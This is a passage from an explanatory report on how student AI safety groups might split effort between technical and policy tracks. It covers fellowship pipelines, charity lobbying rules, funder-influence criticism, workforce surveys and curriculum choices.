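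GovAI is more open to undergraduates. They can leave its fellowship with a publication and contacts, but not government experience.

Students also have to plan ahead. The deadlines for these three programs fell between June 25 and August 30, 2026, so anyone who took an introductory course that autumn had already missed them. Horizon's successful applicants train part-time from January to March, look for a host in April and May, and usually start in the summer, about a year after applying. Horizon also runs a virtual career program from September to May. The La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) recommends it to people including graduate students who want to do policy projects alongside their research.

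Horizon says over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles. At TechCongress, about a third of former fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks or civil society groups, and a third return to industry in more policy-oriented jobs. These are good results, but both programs choose people with strong records, many of whom might have found policy work anyway.

IAPS's fellowship takes people at very different career stages. The 2026 cohort has 28 members, ten of them senior fellows, including a former top Army official and a Marine Corps pilot. At least two members, Perales Valdes and a second-year student at the University of North Carolina, are undergraduates. One senior fellow had recently finished a GovAI fellowship, so some people use one placement to reach another.

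Some universities arrange placements themselves. Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy* (2024) describes a ten-week summer program that sent 12 fellows to Washington that year. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI ran the program with the university's ethics center. The main track was for graduate students who had taken technical courses, and the ethics center ran another for undergraduates. One fellow worked for a Senate committee on a bill about how the federal government buys and uses AI, and helped gather comments from more than 100 organizations and experts. Stanford students could thus get experience in Congress before finishing their degrees.

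### Lobbying, party labels and funders

Many student groups depend on money from charities, and US tax law limits how much charities can lobby. A charity with tax-exempt status under section 501(c)(3) can lose that status if lobbying becomes a substantial part of its work. The IRS, the federal tax agency, defines lobbying as contacting legislators or their staff to propose, support or oppose legislation, or urging the public to do so. It considers volunteers' time as well as spending when it judges whether the amount is substantial. These charities may not campaign for candidates at all, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025) explains.

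These rules allow most of what student groups do. Teaching people about policy is not lobbying, and neither is advising a federal agency on its own rules and plans. The Alliance for Justice, which advises charities on advocacy, says charities can do as much of such advising as they like, so Georgia Tech's RFI replies seem safe. Its demonstration to congressional staff would also count as education if the students only showed what the models did, but asking the staff to support a particular bill would be lobbying.

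Some organizations want students to lobby. The Center for AI Policy's *Policy Advocacy Network* aimed to mobilize student AI safety groups around legislation, and the center recruited volunteers from these groups to meet their elected representatives in Washington. In April 2026, PauseAI US held a conference on grassroots lobbying that overlapped with the student careers conference by two days. *PauseCon US* (De Simone, 2026) invited participants to learn lobbying tactics and meet their elected officials. Students are free to attend such events as citizens, but a charity that pays for their trip may have to count the cost as lobbying.

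The law is less strict about students' own political speech. According to FIRE, a free speech organization, student groups don't endanger their university's tax status by taking partisan positions, as long as their speech is clearly separate from the university's. A funder can still set stricter terms.

A group that obeys every tax rule can still get a reputation for favoring one party. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* covers two organizations that promote AI safety bills in Republican-led states. One of the organizations replied that it supports legislators from both parties. If AI safety comes to be seen as a left-wing cause, students who list an AI safety group on their résumés may find it harder to get hired in Republican offices. AIPA's rule on speakers and its place within a foreign-policy society offer some protection against this, and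 GovAI advertises its Washington fellowship as bipartisan.

The funding of fellows has also drawn criticism. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) recounts in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation each had such a fellow, and that a fellow in a fourth senator's office had come straight from OpenAI. Critics saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to leading AI companies. They also feared that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrain those companies sooner. The arrangement was legal, since a 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay fellows who work in government.

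The programs' current rules address part of this criticism. Horizon pays its fellows, but the host organization supervises and directs all their work. TechCongress fellows must follow congressional ethics rules and sign a statement that their past and present activities and sources of financial support create no conflict of interest. These safeguards limit what a fellow can do for a funder, but they don't affect the funder's influence over who gets the job. An adviser who sincerely believes that long-term risks matter most will give different advice from one who doesn't, even without instructions. Open Philanthropy also funded university AI safety groups, so it could have supported a student's first discussion group and, a few years later, that student's salary in a Senate office.

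## How groups should divide effort between governance and technical work

In late 2022, the founder of the University of Southern California (USC) group asked the Harvard and MIT organizers whether a governance track was worth the recruiting effort when all the USC group's members were technical. In the thread under *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, a Harvard organizer replied at length about research projects, reading groups and curricula, but didn't address the governance question.

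A full argument for a policy track needs four premises. Organizers usually argue for one or two of them at a time, so this is a reconstruction and not anyone's stated position:

- The field needs more governance people at the margin, so that one extra person would add something.
- Students can become useful in governance in time to affect the important decisions.
- A student group can find suitable students and teach them.
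- The gain is larger than whatever the technical program loses.

All four have to hold. Even if governance is badly short of people, a student group could be the wrong organization to supply them.

### Does the field need more governance people?

In an April 2026 review of about three years of writing on hiring in AI safety, a fieldbuilder expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships that year. The reviewer also counted roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships and guessed that they produce fellows "in the mid-hundreds" each year. If that means about 500, technical programs produce four or five fellows for every one in governance and policy.

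The gap may be smaller. An estimate from the same month gave the same range, 2,000 to 2,500, for research fellowships in general, apparently including policy ones. If that total already includes the 500, the ratio is three or four to one.

These figures measure supply and don't show how many people employers want. If 500 governance fellows were competing for 100 jobs while 2,000 technical fellows competed for 1,000, governance would be the more crowded field despite having far fewer trainees. Those job numbers are invented because the reviewer found almost no recent public information about what governance organizations need, and was less certain about this part of the field than any other. Some unpublished data suggested a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. A student group can't produce experienced political operators, but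 it can start training people in both technical subjects and policy.

Advocates make a stronger case for policy work. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the think tank CeSIA, argues that companies and governments already know of useful safety measures but aren't applying them. For example, the US government's AI Action Plan mentions screening synthetic DNA orders, which would make it harder to build a dangerous pathogen, but screening still isn't mandatory. The author blames low awareness, and estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

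A word search of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance found "cyber" in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Exact matching understates the concern, since a commenter found that about 7% of the submissions raised the risk of losing control of AI in some form, though that share is still low.

This argument supports only some policy tracks. Its author thinks US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate and should have at least as many advocates as researchers. A student who goes from a discussion group to a governance research fellowship would make that imbalance slightly worse. The author mainly recommends talking to senior officials repeatedly, which undergraduates are badly placed to do. But the author also wants to reach staffers and advisers, and a student could become one within a few years. Students can also answer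 open consultations, which the author recommends because few submissions mention the most serious risks.

CeSIA's head also cites a February 2026 survey of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in work on catastrophic risks. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to have their answers published. When asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, they favored advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US–China relations. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options.

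A critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, and had then promoted memos arguing for some of the same priorities. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. A more basic problem for student groups is that the question was about resources for the whole field, so someone could want far more money for policy and still doubt that it should be spent on undergraduates. One respondent thought that recruiting experienced people who could found organizations mattered much more than training junior people.

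Kairos, which funds many of the groups, argued in April 2026 that the scarcest people were instead generalists, such as program managers, operations staff and founders. It said that research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five meet the core requirements. If this is right, moving students from a technical reading group to a governance one does little to ease the worst shortage. Letting them organize something might do more. The eight students who ran the April careers conference in Washington were practicing generalist work.

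The head of an advocacy organization reports a shortage of advocates, and an organization with a residency for generalists reports a shortage of generalists. Each claim supports the organization's own work, but both may be right, since people often start organizations to fill gaps they have noticed. Neither has published vacancy figures that would let an outsider check. The evidence moderately supports putting more people into policy work, and gives much less support for training more junior governance researchers.

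### Can students become useful in time?

*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025) argues that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do nearly all remote jobs, so training them is useful only if they contribute before then. It recommends that groups favor people who could have a meaningful impact within two or three years, and that they steer technically skilled students who can't contribute to technical safety within three years toward governance or technical governance. The author thinks governance is quicker to learn because it has less established research to catch up on.

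This three-year rule is incomplete. A student who would need four years to become a useful safety researcher might need five to become useful in policy, so the organizer has to estimate both times.

The deadline has also moved slightly later. The author cited a forecast by AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that gave a 38% chance of human researchers becoming obsolete in 2025 or 2026. Those years are almost over, and it hasn't happened yet. In the February 2026 survey, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do more than 90% of jobs, including manual ones, by 2033. On that estimate, a student who started a four-year degree in autumn 2026 would have about three years to work after graduating, enough for a junior post and perhaps a second job, but not for a gradual rise to a senior role.

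The short-timelines advice also cites the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which had moved governance above technical research in its ranking. This was accurate at the time. *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024), published by 80,000 Hours, ranked AI governance and policy first and technical safety research second. The reasons included a growing number of policy jobs, industry resistance to regulation, and the many technical people who were choosing governance because they thought they could make a bigger difference there. 80,000 Hours also said technical research would still be the best option for many people who were suited to it.

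By June 2026 the ranking was out of date. 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* lists more than 20 paths without numbering them and labels six as a "key bottleneck", including technical governance and AI safety fieldbuilding. Technical safety research, AI policy research and AI policy in the US government all lack the label. An organizer can still cite 80,000 Hours to support technical governance, but not to claim that governance as a whole beats technical work.

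Government careers also advance slowly. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because reaching a senior position usually takes a long time. Security clearances can take many months, and senior posts often require a graduate degree. The first job may have nothing to do with AI, since *The US AI policy landscape* advises people early in their policy careers to first build knowledge and other career assets in whatever role offers them.

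Some people get into policy work quickly. In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi, the 80,000 Hours cofounder Benjamin Todd said it was very possible to move into policy and government, among other fields, in a couple of months. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes someone who found an AI policy job three months after leaving a software job, though the writer warns that the story may not generalize. Gaining influence in the job can still take much longer. A new congressional staffer may have influence within a year, since members of Congress rely on their staff for expertise, but a new analyst in a large federal agency probably won't.

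Kairos gives the most optimistic estimate of how soon participants have an impact. When it started in 2024, it estimated that its most promising participants would take one to three years. In 2026 it lowered that to around five to nine months, and became more eager to support student groups as a result. It attributes the shorter estimate mainly to urgency, as more people were dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to work on AI safety directly.

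The estimate of five to nine months covers roughly the top 30% of people in Pathfinder and the top 10% in the research mentoring program. Kairos doesn't say how long the others take, and it doesn't separate policy from technical work. The figure probably doesn't hold equally for both, because a gifted programmer can leave university and start running experiments almost immediately, while a student who leaves to work on policy gives up the degree that TechCongress and most government employers expect. The estimate is believable for campaigning, advocacy or a junior research post, and Kairos does mention people canvassing for political candidates, but it is probably far too short for federal jobs.

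State government may suit students in a hurry better than the federal government. 80,000 Hours says that states act much faster and that their jobs are less competitive, though Congress could override what states do. It thinks the most valuable posts tend to be in California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington State, which together have many universities.

### What each group has to work with

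Whether a group can find and teach policy students depends heavily on its location and members. George Washington University has plenty of politics students, and its group can get speakers from nearby, but the group's members struggled with the technical basics. A group like that should spend most of its program on policy and any spare effort on finding a computer scientist who can teach.

Georgia Tech already has the technical knowledge, and its AI safety group shows that a technical university outside Washington can also send people into policy. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* lists members' placements at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and on Meta's alignment team, as well as at IAPS, Horizon, the American Enterprise Institute and the Georgia House of Representatives, which is in the group's own city. The list doesn't show how many people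 went to each, or how many would have got there without the group.

The University of British Columbia group was in the hardest position of the three because it had nobody who could facilitate a governance course, and good readings wouldn't have solved that. *AI Safety University Organizing* reports that most organizers thought BlueDot Impact's alignment and governance curricula gave them a strong foundation, so a new group can have a syllabus in an afternoon. Experienced people are much harder to find. Yixiong and Parv report that a shortage of qualified mentors at Georgia Tech meant that for a long time only the most involved members did any research, technical or governance.

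The HAIST organizer told the Southern California founder that a group without experienced mentors should teach machine learning skills and not start a technical research program, because badly mentored projects frustrate students and might put them off the subject. The same seems likely for governance, since a student who spends eight weeks in a confusing discussion of export controls may conclude that the subject itself is muddled. A group without a governance facilitator would do better to train one first through an online course.

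### What the technical program gives up

A policy track has almost no effect on the technical program if a law student leads it, law students attend it, and the budget easily covers its dinners. The effect is much larger if the only person able to teach policy is also the best technical facilitator.

HAIST and MAIA's numbers from autumn 2022 give a rough idea of the tradeoff between the two tracks. Late in the semester, the governance discussion groups had seven people left on average and the technical groups had four or five, so governance kept more students per facilitator. But a commenter on the organizers' update, who hoped to run a similar program at Stanford, guessed that the governance students were mostly people already interested in the subject and not representative of a larger intake. If so, a third or fourth governance group might have kept no more students than a technical one.

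It also matters which part of the technical program shrinks. The Harvard and MIT organizers thought they had spent too much effort on beginners and too little on advanced reading groups and engineering training. By that standard, replacing one of the 13 introductory technical groups with a third governance group would have done little harm, and less than taking the facilitator from an advanced group.

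Running a second program also takes organizers' time, and some people think they should already be spending less of it on groups. According to the short-timelines advice, the most impactful careers to come out of university groups have often been the organizers' own. Organizers who do impactful research are therefore advised not to give up full-time research to organize more, and to run activities that help their own work, such as a reading group on papers they already wanted to read. One commenter agreed, and regretted much of the time they had spent starting a safety club in college because it left them less time to build skills for direct work.

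By contrast, Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) argues that an organizer who gets one equally talented friend into the field for life has nearly doubled their own lifetime impact. Bergal makes field-building grants at Coefficient Giving. In a 2023 survey by Bergal's team, 82 of 329 people working in or likely to enter the field named a university group among the four biggest influences on their careers, more than named any other influence. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* adds that the work is badly neglected because most people with the right skills prefer research or policy.

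The survey is weaker evidence for a policy track than it appears. Bergal acknowledges that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do field-building themselves, and that the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when many of the groups were effective altruism clubs. A respondent can also name an influence that had only a small effect. Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that having people at Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety "maybe" sped things up by six months or so, and led to a summer fellowship.

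Bringing someone into the field six months sooner adds far less than a whole career, but it may still be worth an organizer's time. Six months is about 1,000 working hours, while an organizer who works 15 hours a week for a 14-week semester spends 210. If an hour of the new person's work were worth as much as an hour of the organizer's, the work gained would be worth almost five times the organizer's semester. The advantage disappears if the organizer is already an unusually good researcher or if five organizers share the credit.

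This suggests dividing effort between tracks by matching each organizer to the subject they want to work in. An aspiring interpretability researcher learns something useful each week from running a technical reading group, but would get less out of running a policy group for the sake of balance and would probably teach it worse. If nobody in a group wants a policy career, that is a good reason not to run a policy track yet.

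### Separate tracks or a shared core

A group with enough students and facilitators for both subjects still has to decide how far to separate them. NAISI's *Nottingham's Student-Run AI Safety Group*, from the University of Nottingham, lists one organizer for a technical stream and another for a governance stream, and each stream has its own fellowship curriculum. This lets organizers teach the subject they know and students study only the one that interests them, but students can finish without learning anything about the other subject.

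Students who take only one track lose out if the most useful people are those who know both governance and technical work. The April 2026 review and the 80,000 Hours list both suggest this is so, though neither gives figures on vacancies. A few shared weeks at the start, as at Oxford in early 2025, would teach policy students what training a model involves and show programmers why a regulator might care. The shared part has to be short, because six weeks of mathematics would drive away law students.

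Students may learn more from working on something together than from sitting through the same introduction. The short-timelines advice recommends answering government requests for comments to test whether a student suits policy work, since think tanks spend much of their time on such replies. It suggests treating each reply as a small research project on one to three narrow questions and asking a professor to supervise. At Georgia Tech, writing these replies brought public policy students into a technical group.

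This would also have been reasonable for the Southern California group in 2022. Its members were all technical and it apparently had no governance facilitator, so it had little reason to recruit new kinds of students for a full track. It could have asked a few interested members to spend three weeks answering one agency's questions about testing AI systems, where their technical knowledge would have helped. If several of them had wanted to do it again, the founder would have had the start of a policy track and someone to lead it.
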